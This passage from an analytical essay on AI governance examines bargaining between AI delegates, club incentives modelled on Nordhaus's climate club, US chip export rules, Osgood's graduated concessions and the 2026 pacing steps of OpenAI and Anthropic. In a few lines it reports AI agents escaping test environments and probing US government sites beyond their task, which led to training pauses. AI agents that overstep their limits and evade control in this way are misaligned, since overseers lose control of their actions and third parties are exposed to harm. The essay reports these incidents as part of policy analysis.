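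Disagreement between delegates about the facts can have the same effect. One delegate may think its threat is credible while the other thinks the threat is a bluff, and the conflict escalates.

Greater intelligence may not solve these problems. The delegates could try to agree on a standard of fairness first, but each standard favours someone, so they would face another bargain of the same kind. The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks developers are in a better position to settle the matter in advance, because they know less about which standard would favour them and so have less reason to fight over the choice. They could train their systems in compatible ways or build a single system together. Not every developer has to take part, since any two who make their delegates compatible benefit.

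There is some evidence that bargaining norms depend on upbringing in people and on training in AI models. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum, and if the other rejects the offer, both get nothing. The Center on Long-Term Risk cites research in which the average offer among Western university students was usually 42–48%, while averages in fifteen small-scale societies ranged from 25% to 57%. When Liang and Xu had copies of the same AI model negotiate with each other, buyers got an average of 40% of the gains with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Qwen.

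Nearly all of Liang and Xu's negotiations still ended in agreement, so the different styles mostly affected who got more. That is reassuring about ordinary contracts, but less so about a territorial dispute between governments, where delegates might have made firm commitments beforehand and a single breakdown could lead to war.

### Outsiders and the single actor

A deal can be good for both parties and bad for everyone else. If a laboratory and a cloud company each gain 5 from speeding up a risky training run, but other people lose 20 from the extra danger, the world is worse off by 10. Deals like this still follow the summation rule, but they reduce the total. Tools that make bargaining easier will produce more of these deals too, including price-fixing.

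Two parties can also gain by leaving out a third. In the experiment by Godazgar and colleagues, any two players could divide the 12 points between themselves, and about 42% of agreements left one player out. Even a neutral mediator would not prevent this if it served only the two people who hired it.

Even many good deals don't prevent a catastrophe that a single actor can cause. A thousand companies could each gain a million dollars from better contracts without reducing the chance that someone outside those contracts releases a pathogen.

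Deals with the dangerous actors themselves are different, because the benefit of each deal depends on how risky the other actors are. If ten actors each have an independent 1% chance of causing a disaster, the chance that at least one does is 9.6%. Each deal that persuades one actor to give up the dangerous activity lowers that chance by 0.9 to 1 percentage point, so the benefits almost add up. If each actor has a 50% chance instead, the first deal lowers the overall chance only from 99.9% to 99.8%, and nine deals still leave it at 50%.

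Bilateral deals are therefore a reasonable way to reduce many small risks of accidents, such as careless handling of dangerous models. They work badly when the risk comes from a few actors who are likely to do harm, some of whom will refuse to bargain. Paying for restraint also gives others a reason to acquire the dangerous capability so that someone will pay them to give it up.

### From pairs to a general agreement

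Ten governments would need 45 bilateral agreements to connect every pair. For some purposes, such as exchanging warnings about AI incidents, those agreements might achieve most of what a general agreement would. Other purposes require more than two parties from the start. In the earlier example of ten developers, a developer that holds back a dangerous project loses 3 and gives every developer, including itself, a benefit of 1. If two developers agreed to hold back, each would have a net loss of 1. A group needs at least four members before they gain anything.

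An agreement that benefits two parties on their own may either help or hinder a larger one. Suppose a joint monitoring system would give each of three governments a benefit of 12 at a cost of 5, for a net gain of 7. Two of them first build a smaller system, which gives each a benefit of 8 at a cost of 3, for a net gain of 5. The joint system would now bring each of those two an extra benefit of 4, which is less than its cost of 5.

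| If the pair moves to the joint system | Extra benefit to each of the two | Extra cost to each of the two | Net change for each of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| They can reuse the first system | 4 | 2 | +2 |
| They have to start again | 4 | 5 | −1 |

If the two governments can reuse their equipment, the bilateral agreement is a step towards the general one. If they can't, they will settle for a net gain of 5 when all three could have had 7, and the third government will get nothing. The third government could still make the joint system possible by paying each of the others 2, leaving it a net gain of 3. An AI mediator might be quite useful for finding such a payment.

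Governments could also expand existing deals with the method Yang and Nyarko tested, in which the old agreement stands unless everyone accepts a better one, so no government would risk what it already had. But the method becomes less reliable as the group grows. In their experiment, about 93% of individuals accepted the mediator's proposal. If ten parties each independently accepted a proposal at that rate, all ten would accept it only about 47% of the time.

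Experience from bilateral deals could raise that figure. Two governments that have tested an inspection procedure can show the others what it costs and whether it leaks secrets, just as a known history helped Weber's groups grow. A working bilateral deal also gives a later holdout less leverage, as any fallback does. But it makes its members less eager to enlarge the agreement, particularly if they have an advantage over the governments they left out.

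## Benefits reserved for members

Members who want to enlarge an agreement can offer newcomers a club good, which members share and outsiders don't get. Buchanan, who had analysed the costs of unanimity with Tullock, founded the theory of such goods in his 1965 paper *An Economic Theory of Clubs*.

James Buchanan wanted to know how many people should share a club good. Each new member reduces what the others pay but adds to the crowding. Suppose a swimming pool costs $100 a year, and each member loses $1 worth of enjoyment a year for every person in the club. With n members, each one's share of the bill plus lost enjoyment comes to 100/n + n dollars. This total is lowest with ten members, at $20 each, so the club should stop admitting people after the tenth.

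A club that shares computing power has a reason to stay small, because its members compete for that power. It may therefore leave out parties whose participation a training cap needs. Sharing warnings about AI accidents gives a club no such reason, because a warning is just as useful to one reader if a hundred others see it.

*Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus, 2015) lists four conditions for a successful club. The members share something like a public good, each gains even after paying its dues, they can exclude or penalise outsiders with little loss to themselves, and no member wants to leave.

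### How exclusion changes the decision to join

Suppose ten developers can each adopt a safety practice. Each adoption lowers the adopter's own payoff by 5 and raises each of the ten developers' payoffs, including the adopter's, by 2. Adopters also form a club, which might give each member an exclusive benefit worth 4.

| What the other nine do | Payoff from staying out | Payoff from joining, no exclusive benefit | Payoff from joining, exclusive benefit of 4 |
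|---|---|---|---|
| None join | 0 | −3 | 1 |
| All join | 18 | 15 | 19 |

Without the exclusive benefit, a developer always does better by 3 if it stays out, so nobody joins and everyone earns 0, although all ten would earn 15 each if they all joined. With the exclusive benefit, a developer always does better by 1 if it joins, so everyone does. The club needs to cover only the 3 that a developer doesn't recover through the public good, not the whole cost of 5. A penalty of 4 on outsiders would have the same effect on the decision.

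The example assumes that the first member gets the full 4, but some exclusive benefits depend on how many others have joined. If members exchange only accident reports, each might gain 0.5 for every other member. A developer would then join only if at least seven others did. Everyone joining and nobody joining would both be equilibria, so the club would be as hard to start as the agreement it was meant to help.

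### Why agreements without exclusive benefits stay small

Claude d'Aspremont and colleagues introduced the standard test of whether a group will hold together in a 1983 paper on cartels. Let M(m) be a member's payoff in a group of m, and let N(m) be an outsider's payoff when the group has m members. The group is internally stable if no member gains by leaving:

M(m) ≥ N(m − 1).

It is externally stable if no outsider gains by joining:

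N(m) ≥ M(m + 1).

Barrett studied environmental treaties in 1994 and found that self-enforcing agreements usually have few members. An agreement could keep many members only if full cooperation would achieve little more than countries would achieve separately. Nordhaus calls the general result the "small coalition paradox".

A simple model shows why this happens. Suppose each unit of pollution a country cuts is worth 1 to each of ten identical countries, and cutting q units costs the country q²/2. A country acting alone cuts 1 unit. Each member of a group of m counts the benefits to every member, so it cuts m units.

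| Members in the group | Payoff from staying | Payoff from leaving |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 9.5 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 11.5 |
| 4 | 14 | 15.5 |
| 10 | 50 | 81.5 |

A member of a group of four does better by leaving, because the other three still cut 3 units each and the leaver saves most of its own cost. Only groups of two or three are stable, which matches Nordhaus's finding in a similar model. Each member of a group of three gets a payoff of 11.5, compared with 9.5 if nobody cooperates and 50 if everybody does.

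An exclusive benefit can hold a larger group together, but how large the benefit must be depends on how much the members promise. If all ten promise to cut 2 units, each gets 18. A member that leaves while the others keep their promises gets 18.5, so an exclusive benefit of 0.5 is enough to keep it in. If they promise 5 units, each gets 37.5, and the exclusive benefit has to be 8. If they promise the ideal 10 units, it has to be 40.5, so the last improvements require by far the largest increases in the exclusive benefit.

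Barrett's result applies to benefits that add up as members join, and the result is different for a benefit that requires everyone to take part. In the earlier adoption game, a party that left the full group would lose a net gain of 3, so the full group is stable without any exclusive benefit, but a group with no members is also stable.

An exclusive benefit can reduce the risk of joining first. If each member immediately received 0.5, a party would join if it saw at least a 12.5% chance that all the others would, instead of 25%. With ten parties deciding independently, each other party would need a 79% chance of joining, down from 86%. If the immediate benefit were worth more than the joining cost of 1, a party should join whatever it expected the others to do.

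### Nordhaus's climate club

Nordhaus proposes a club in which each member sets a carbon price at least as high as an agreed target, and all members put the same percentage tariff on all imports from non-members. The tariff doesn't depend on how much carbon went into the goods, because its main purpose is to get countries to join.

Most sanctions also hurt the country that imposes them, which makes the threat less believable. Nordhaus relies on economic estimates that a small tariff benefits the country that imposes it, mostly at the expense of the country whose goods it taxes. The members would therefore want to carry out the threat.

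He gives the example of the United States deciding whether to join when the target is $25 per ton of carbon dioxide and the other high-income countries are already members. Without tariffs, it is $8.2 billion a year better off staying out, but with a 4% tariff it is $44.1 billion a year better off joining.

Nordhaus then simulated 15 regions under 44 combinations of target price and tariff. The table shows some of the results.

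| Target price per ton | Tariff on non-members | Regions that join, out of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Any | None | 0 |
| $25 | 1% | 9 |
| $25 | 2% or more | All |
| $50 | 2% | About 3, with no stable group |
| $50 | 6% | 13 |
| $100 | 9% | About 4, with no stable group |

At a target carbon price of $50, a tariff of 5% or more achieved over 90% of the possible gains from cooperation. At $100, cutting emissions was so expensive that most regions preferred to pay the tariff, which was also a weaker threat because there were few members to levy it. At medium tariffs, the resulting average carbon price was lower with a target of $100 than with a target of $50. When Nordhaus started with the original members of the Kyoto Protocol and no tariffs, the group collapsed every time.

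These results are encouraging for modest AI commitments, such as minimum security standards, if a club can find a benefit as valuable as trade. They are less useful for a training cap. With a $50 target and a 6% tariff, two regions stay out and the club still achieves most of its purpose, because every region's cuts reduce total emissions. A training cap could fail completely if one leading power stayed out. Nordhaus acknowledges that a catastrophic threshold would raise different issues, and his model doesn't include one. He also assumes that the club's treaty forbids retaliation and that everyone complies.

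### What an AI club could offer

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) suggests that sharing access to frontier AI could encourage states to join a system of rules. It calls the idea speculative and warns that AI with both civilian and military uses may be hard to distribute widely.

A good club benefit would be easy to keep from outsiders and safe to give to members, and withholding it would not endanger anyone. None of the main candidates has all three properties.

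| Benefit | Can the club exclude outsiders? | Does sharing it spread dangerous capability? | Does withholding it make everyone less safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote computing power | Mostly | Yes, but the provider can cut it off | Somewhat, if outsiders build data centres nobody can inspect |
| Advanced chips | Partly | Yes, and members can keep them after leaving | Somewhat, for the same reason |
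| Frontier model access | For some months | Yes, especially for hacking | Yes, because outsiders lose a tool for defence |
| Security help | Yes | Only a little | Yes, because thieves can use a stolen model anywhere |
| Incident alerts | Partly | Only if they explain how to repeat an attack | Yes |

#### Computing power and chips

Computing power is probably the most attractive benefit, since every frontier developer wants more of it. A cloud company can close a customer's account or limit what the customer uses its machines for. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, proposes a small version of this reward. Developers, cloud companies and government agencies would file plans for responding to particular AI emergencies, and those with good plans might get access to public computing resources.

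Chips are worse for this purpose than rented computing power because the club can't easily take them back. Suppose a shipment is worth 4 a year to a member for five years. Once the chips arrive, the member can break the rules and still get the full 20. If the club rents out the same computing power instead, a member that breaks the rules loses whatever it has not yet used. A club that supplies chips could deliver them in small batches or use the licensing described earlier, in which chips stop working without regular authorisation.

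Keeping chips from outsiders is also harder than one might expect given how few manufacturers there are. In July 2026, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused the Chinese developer Moonshot of acquiring servers with banned Nvidia chips and of using others in Thailand, according to *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026). Moonshot didn't respond to a request for comment.

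#### Models

A developer can refuse to serve customers outside the club, but the benefit to members lasts only until outsiders have something as good. If open models keep following closed ones as quickly as they have on cyber tasks, members get a lead of four to seven months. Outsiders can shorten that lead through distillation, or training a model on the answers of a more capable one. Kratsios also accused Moonshot of doing this with Anthropic's Fable.

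Members could misuse the models they receive. The hacking ability that makes a model dangerous also makes it useful for finding weaknesses before criminals do. If a club keeps its best model from a hospital system in a non-member country, that system is easier to attack, and attackers who break in may also be able to reach members' networks. As a compromise, the club could give outsiders the fixes the model finds but not the model itself.

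#### Security help and alerts

Help protecting model weights is easy to withhold, because it requires experts to visit and advise. But a dangerous model stolen from the least secure developer can harm everyone, and that developer may well be outside the club. Withholding help to pressure that developer would leave the most serious security weakness unfixed. Outsiders might refuse the help anyway, since a rival's experts would learn how their defences work.

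Incident alerts are the clearest case of a benefit that a club shouldn't reserve for members. Alerting outsiders too takes almost no extra effort, and an outsider that hears about a dangerous failure may avoid repeating it. Members can still keep some details to themselves. For example, an alert could warn everyone that agents had escaped from a certain kind of test environment, while only trusted members learned how they escaped. Mengesha points to the International Health Regulations, which require states to report serious health threats within fixed times, as a model for spreading warnings quickly.

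Computing power and frontier models would attract a rival most and could also make it more dangerous. Security help and alerts are safer to share, but withholding them from nonmembers endangers members too. A club could therefore reasonably give alerts and basic security advice to everyone and reserve closely supervised computing power for members.

### When the dangerous actor stays outside

The actors who join a club may already be the least dangerous. In Nordhaus's simulations, regions that could cut emissions cheaply joined most readily. Canada joined in 88% of the combinations with a tariff, while South Africa, whose economy depends heavily on carbon, joined in only 45%.

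AI developers would probably sort themselves in the same way. Suppose a careful developer would have to spend 2 to meet the club's rules, because it already follows most of them, and a careless one would have to spend 8. Each would get 2 back through the public good and an exclusive benefit of 4 if it joined. The careful developer joins because it gains 4, though its behaviour hardly changes, and the careless one stays out because it would lose 2.

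This matters much more for a single-actor harm than for carbon emissions. If nine developers each have an independent 1% chance of causing a disaster and a tenth has a 20% chance, the chance of at least one disaster is 27%. A club that halves the risk from each of the nine would reduce this to 24%, whereas persuading only the tenth to halve its risk would reduce it to 18%. The club would do better to offer the careless developer a larger benefit, although the careful members might resent this and others might exaggerate their costs to get the same treatment.

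Some actors would never join on any terms. No club would admit a terrorist group, and the group wouldn't want to follow the rules. The club can only try to keep dangerous tools away from the group, and it is too late for that if the group has already downloaded a model that lets it do enough damage.

The objection is therefore very strong against a club that relies on incentives to prevent every harm that one actor could cause alone. It is weaker when the dangerous outsider is a company or government that wants the club's benefits and could change its behaviour to get them. The club then has to make clear what the outsider must do to join.

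### Slowing a rival and persuading it to join

In November 2026, the United States tightened its control over access to advanced AI chips, one of the most valuable of these benefits. American rules already restricted sales of the chips to China, but Chinese companies could rent them in other countries. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) said a new rule would prevent this workaround.

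The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a licensing rule in force since November 19. A supplier needs a licence to provide advanced chips if it knows they will go into a data centre that gives "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. The rule applies worldwide and also covers companies whose ultimate parent is in one of those places.

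The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them reach the threshold. Linked data centres count together. Data centres already above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence if they want to continue the service. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the buyer is American-owned.

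The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports how the rule could affect two Chinese developers, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter. Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months, and expects the interval to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. Z.AI has already missed its November target for GLM-5.5, partly because American companies have become better at preventing distillation. The rule could delay the model until early 2027 or later.

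These are forecasts, and Moonshot's assumes a complete loss of access. If they are right, the rule would slow both companies a fair amount. When a developer releases a model every six months, its latest model is three months old on average. With a year between releases, the average is six months. If other Chinese developers slowed down as much, defenders might get about three extra months before open models matched today's best closed ones. But shortages also encourage substitutes. Z.AI has released GLM-5.4, which it says can match models about three or four times its size.

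#### Why denial alone doesn't persuade

Slowing a rival doesn't give it a reason to accept a training cap. Suppose a rival government would lose 5 by accepting a cap and gain 2 from greater safety, and that access to American chips is worth 4 to it.

| American policy on chips | Rival's payoff if it joins the cap | Rival's payoff if it stays out | Does it join? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Available to everyone | 1 | 4 | No |
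| Denied to the rival in any case | −3 | 0 | No |
| Available only if the rival joins | 1 | 0 | Yes |

Denying the rival the chips whether or not it joins leaves it 4 worse off, but staying out is still better by 3, just as it was when everyone could get the chips. The rival's decision changes only if access to the chips depends on joining.

The November rule is much closer to the second policy than to the third. Suppliers can apply for licences, but neither BIS's announcement nor Morrison Foerster's account mentions any safety commitment that China could make in return for access. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, gave a reason to exclude China permanently when he said in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that the most advanced chips are "not for sale to our foremost enemy" and that the rule would help protect America's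 lead.

An earlier American policy, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, was more like a club. It would have sorted countries into tiers and offered large chip clusters to those that accepted certain security conditions, though even this rule was not designed to bring China in. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the rule, and the November rule formally removed most of it.

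The exclusion isn't complete. Since January 2026, the United States has considered applications to sell China some less advanced chips, including Nvidia's H200, case by case. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the conditions include enough supply for American customers, testing in the United States and checks on who uses the chips. These conditions could be a starting point for a conditional offer, but they don't require the buyer to develop AI more safely.

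China's commerce ministry objected and promised countermeasures if the United States persisted, but it also called for consultation to settle the two countries' differences, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). In October, while objecting to other American measures against Chinese AI companies, the ministry had urged Washington to make good use of the two countries' AI dialogue, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). Nordhaus's assumption that outsiders won't retaliate doesn't hold here, and a government that expects permanent exclusion might go beyond trade measures and threaten sabotage.

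#### Turning the restriction into an offer

Supporters of the rule can reply that the United States can't offer access in return for restraint while Chinese companies get the same access without promising anything. In the example, a rival that already has the chips stays out, so a government has to be able to deny chips before it can offer them conditionally. The November rule could help with this even if nobody designed it for that purpose.

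The opportunity may not last. If China's chips improve until American ones are worth only 2 more to it, a conditional offer will no longer make up for the net loss of 3. Denying China American chips gives Chinese companies a stronger reason to improve their own. The rule also restricts remote computing, which would have been one of the safer benefits to offer because the provider can cut it off after a violation. The United States has no such control over chips that China makes and runs at home.

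A conditional offer would also have to be believable. If Beijing thinks a later administration will deny the chips anyway, it should discount their value. If it sees a 50% chance of receiving them, the offer is worth 2, and the rival in the example stays out. The pressure falls first on companies like Moonshot, which can't sign a training cap. They can complain to their government about lost computing power, but the government may respond by subsidising Chinese chips.

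## Graduated unilateral initiatives

A rival that distrusts an offer may give more weight to a concession the other side has already made. In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed that the United States make a series of small concessions to the Soviet Union without waiting for a treaty, and make larger ones if the Soviets reciprocated. He called the method graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction, or GRIT.

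### Osgood's method

Osgood saw the arms race as a spiral in which each side's precautions looked like threats to the other and provoked more precautions. One side could start to reverse it like this:

1. It announces publicly that it intends to reduce tension through a series of steps.
2. It announces a particular small step and a date, in terms the rival can verify.
3. It invites the rival to make some concession in return, but doesn't demand one.
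4. It takes the step on schedule, whether or not the rival has replied.
5. If the rival reciprocates, it takes a larger step. If not, it continues for a while with steps that are no riskier.
6. Throughout, it keeps enough weapons to deter an attack. If the rival exploits a concession, it responds just strongly enough to restore the previous position.

Osgood gave some examples in a talk to Tocsin, a student peace group at Harvard. According to *Osgood urges Tocsin to continue pursuit* (1961), the United States could withdraw from some foreign bases, or make its early-warning system work in both directions to show that it didn't intend to strike first. Neither step would have affected the American nuclear arsenal.

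The Belfer Center's *Bold initiatives reduce tensions 50 years ago and today* explains that each step has to be small and reversible enough to leave American security intact, but large enough to convince the adversary that something has really changed.

Osgood's GRIT differs from tit-for-tat, in which a player cooperates at first and then copies the other player's last move. Two tit-for-tat players who become hostile to each other stay hostile, because each keeps copying the other. GRIT can end the hostility because one side makes several concessions before it gets a reply. GRIT also differs from unilateral disarmament, in which a country gives up its weapons whatever its rival does.

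### Laboratory evidence

The psychologist Svenn Lindskold tested Osgood's ideas in the 1970s and 1980s, mostly with students who played repeated prisoner's dilemmas against a preset strategy. In a 1978 experiment by Lindskold and Collins, both groups and individuals cooperated more when the other side announced that it intended to cooperate and then did so than when it played tit-for-tat.

This is decent evidence that announcements help when people can check them against behaviour. But the students could check after every round, and they were playing for small stakes. Governments often can't tell whether a rival has kept its word, and they have to answer to generals and voters who may see any concession as weakness.

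### The Kennedy experiment

On June 10, 1963, President John F. Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries didn't either. Soviet newspapers printed his speech in full. Within days, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, welcomed it and said he had halted production of strategic bombers. The Soviet government stopped objecting to United Nations observers in Yemen, and the American government stopped objecting to full status for Hungary's delegation at the UN. The two governments agreed on a direct communications link on June 20, and on August 5 they and Britain signed a treaty that banned all nuclear tests except underground ones.

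The sociologist Amitai Etzioni named this sequence the "Kennedy experiment" in a 1967 article and thought it supported the theory. He also recognised that the steps required little sacrifice. The United States had recently finished a large series of tests and needed time to study the results, and the Soviet Union would probably have phased out the bombers anyway.

A rival explanation is that the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had frightened both leaders into wanting an agreement. Khrushchev's worsening quarrel with China gave him another reason to improve relations with Washington. Kennedy's halt can't have caused the test-ban talks, because he said in the speech announcing it that Khrushchev had already agreed to them. The halt may have helped the talks succeed, but that is a weaker claim than the Belfer Center's, which is that it led directly to the test ban. The quick Soviet replies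 on unrelated matters, such as Yemen, are somewhat better evidence for Osgood's theory, because the test-ban talks didn't require them.

### The nuclear initiatives of 1991

On September 27, 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy all its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons, including roughly 1,300 artillery shells and 850 warheads for Lance missiles. It would also remove tactical nuclear weapons from its surface ships, attack submarines and land-based naval aircraft. Bush took strategic bombers off alert, along with the long-range missiles that the United States was already due to retire under the START treaty.

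The Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev, replied eight days later. He promised to destroy nuclear artillery shells, nuclear mines and the warheads of short-range missiles, and to remove tactical nuclear weapons from ships and submarines. He also took bombers and 503 long-range missiles off alert and suspended nuclear tests for a year.

These initiatives covered thousands of weapons that no treaty limited, and both governments acted far faster than they could have negotiated a treaty. The cuts were unilateral and reciprocal but not very gradual, because Bush began with a very large step. Neither side could inspect the other's warheads, and American officials later said that Russia had not kept all of its promises.

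The governments may also have been giving up weapons they no longer wanted. The Warsaw Pact's dissolution in July had removed most of the military purpose of short-range weapons in Europe, and a failed coup against Gorbachev in August had raised fears of losing control of warheads scattered across the Soviet Union. The episode is therefore good evidence that unilateral steps can replace slow negotiation between governments that want the same thing, but much weaker evidence that such steps can create trust between governments with different aims.

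### One concession of 100 or ten of 10

Small steps make it less dangerous to go first. Suppose each of two rivals can give up something worth 100 to itself and 150 to the other. If both do, each gains 50, but if only the first does, it loses 100. They could instead divide the exchange into ten steps, with each side giving up something worth 10 to itself and 15 to the other at each step.

Suppose the rival matches every step with probability p and otherwise matches none. A single concession has an expected value of 50p − 100(1 − p), so it is worth making only if p is above 67%. If the first mover instead splits the concession into ten steps and stops as soon as one goes unmatched, the expected value is 50p − 10(1 − p), and p needs to be above only 17%. Osgood wanted the first mover to persist for longer, which increases its loss if the rival never reciprocates.

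| Plan | Loss if the rival never replies | Necessary p |
|---|---|---|
| One concession of 100 | 100 | 67% |
| Steps of 10, stopping after one without a reply | 10 | 17% |
| Steps of 10, stopping after two without a reply | 20 | 29% |
| Steps of 10, stopping after five without a reply | 50 | 50% |

A rival might also match a few steps and then stop. The first side gains 5 from each matched step, so it is 10 ahead after two, and a betrayal at the third only brings it back to zero. Making each step larger than the last, as Osgood recommended, restores some of the risk. If the steps are 10, 20, 30 and 40, and the rival matches the first three but betrays the last, the first side ends with a net loss of 10.

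Small steps also leave the rival less to gain from betrayal. It saves 100 by not matching a concession of 100, but only 10 by not matching a step of 10. If good relations afterwards are worth 30 to it, it will match the small step but not the large concession. But if relations are sure to end after the tenth step, the rival has no reason to match that step, and the first side, expecting this, won't take the step. The ninth step then becomes the last and fails for the same reason, and so on back to the first. Graduated steps therefore work best between rivals who expect to keep dealing with each other.

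#### What a reply reveals

Each reply also gives the first side evidence about its rival, as visible first moves and growing groups gave players evidence about each other in the coordination experiments. Suppose the first side initially sees a 30% chance that its rival is sincere. A sincere rival would match an easy step 90% of the time, while an insincere one might match it 50% of the time to encourage more concessions. One matching reply raises the estimate to 44%, and three raise it to 71%. If the step demands so much that an insincere rival would match it only 10% of the time, a single matching reply raises the estimate to 79%.

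Steps that give up little limit a government's loss if the other side does not reciprocate, but they also reveal little about its intentions. This makes the concessions of 1963 hard to interpret. A government that stops producing an obsolete bomber may want peace, or it may only want to save money.

#### Safeguards that don't work until they are complete

The example assumes that each pair of steps produces a tenth of the benefit, but some safeguards produce their benefit only after the last step. If a training cap is monitored at nine out of ten data centres, a developer could still carry out the forbidden run in the tenth.

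| Steps that both sides complete | Net gain to each if the benefit grows with each step | Net gain to each if it comes only at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | −10 |
| 5 | 25 | −50 |
| 9 | 45 | −90 |
| 10 | 50 | 50 |

In the last column, dividing the concession into steps doesn't cap the loss at 10, because the earlier steps are worthless if the sequence stops. Nine replies should make both sides more confident about the tenth, but nobody is safer in the meantime. A government could begin with steps that are useful by themselves or whose losses it can recover, and delay the rest until every required party has made a conditional commitment.

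### OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

The leading AI developers have some reason to try Osgood's method. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes Altman as saying after the Hugging Face attack that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", but each company fears falling behind if it slows down alone.

OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks after the attack. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement-learning runs were still on hold in August, while smaller ones continued. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the company again stopped training its latest models in September and said it would resume only once it was confident that it had additional safeguards.

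Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a different step that month in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents. He presented this as the first part of a plan, to be followed by common limits among developers in democratic countries and then by global coordination. The plan resembles Osgood's announcement of a series, except that Amodei also called on governments to require other companies to match the step, which would reach companies that would ignore an invitation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) likewise sets out principles for legislation alongside voluntary actions that Anthropic has taken towards them.

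#### An exchange of figures

In November, the two companies began an exchange over how to measure progress. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 2 means the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next token (a word or part of a word) as if it were choosing between two equally likely ones. Developers usually work with the logarithm of perplexity, called loss, which is lower when predictions are better.

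On November 22, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's figures for models going back to GPT-3.5. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) acknowledged that this showed competitors more clearly where OpenAI stood, but thought that shared safety measures were urgent enough to justify it. He proposed "common limits" that developers would promise not to cross until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

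Altman and Brockman's proposal for limits followed on November 30. They wrote that the limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew, and that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. But Constantin notes that they didn't say where that limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules.

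On the same day, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz called on Anthropic, Google and other developers to publish their own figures. He argued in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) that the figures would show how fast each company was progressing, even if nobody could yet compare them between companies. Anthropic's chief science officer did so four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He said he was "responding in kind" and was eager to collaborate on shared measures, but he criticised loss as the basis for a limit.

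| Step | Unilateral? | Costly? | Observable? | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's September pause | Yes | Yes, in lost time | Mainly through OpenAI's own statements | Yes, by resuming |
| Anthropic's outside evaluators | Yes | Somewhat, since they see secrets | Partly | Yes, though they keep what they have learned |
| OpenAI's published figures | Yes | Somewhat, since they help rivals | Yes, but hard to check | No |
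| Anthropic's published figures | Yes, in reply to OpenAI's | Somewhat, for the same reason | Yes, but hard to check | No |
| The proposed capability limits | No, they need agreement | Not yet | Not yet | Nothing to reverse |

The pauses were probably the biggest sacrifice among these steps. Altman and Brockman wrote that the September one came "at a real competitive cost". But OpenAI paused because it was having trouble controlling its agents, which would have been a good reason even if it had no rivals. A competitor therefore can't conclude much from the pauses about whether OpenAI would also slow down for the sake of an agreement.

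The published figures are the closest to what Osgood had in mind. OpenAI disclosed its figures and invited others to follow, and Anthropic matched it within twelve days. The exchange shows that the two companies can reciprocate, but on a step that demanded fairly little of them. Neither had to train a model more slowly, and neither can take its figures back if the other stops cooperating.

#### What outsiders can verify

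OpenAI calculated its figures on text from its own codebase, so outsiders can't easily repeat the measurement. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also gives figures for how much of its research is done by AI, how well it oversees its agents and how it allocates computing power. Anthropic says outside evaluators will monitor these figures, which could help when outsiders can't easily repeat a measurement. Anthropic expects the figures to shift if developers coordinate to slow down, so they could help show whether a promised slowdown was real.

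An early test was only a partial success. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had extensive access to Anthropic to study how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it could have helped other developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to say where the redactions mattered. A competitor can learn a good deal from this only if it is willing to trust METR rather than judge the evidence for itself.

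#### Is loss a good basis for a limit?

In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) points out a technical problem with the measure. Anthropic's models split text into more tokens than OpenAI's do, so each token is easier to predict. Two equally good models might each have a total loss of 1,400 over the same passage. If one splits the passage into 2,000 tokens and the other into 2,500, their losses per token are 0.70 and 0.56, so the second appears much closer to any fixed limit. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would solve this, and OpenAI staff replied that an adjustment would not be hard.

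A more serious objection is that loss reflects only the first stage of training, before reinforcement learning teaches a model to solve problems and carry out tasks. Mowshowitz observes that GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss as GPT-4, which was almost three years older, so a limit on loss would have missed nearly all the progress between them. Kaplan also argues that loss is easy to game and that limiting it would push developers towards more reinforcement learning. In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman prefers to cap computing power, partly because developers held at a fixed loss would keep discovering better training methods and could advance suddenly once the limit ended. Davidmanheim replied that loss is harder to game than most alternatives, but agreed that limiting only the first stage of training is not enough.

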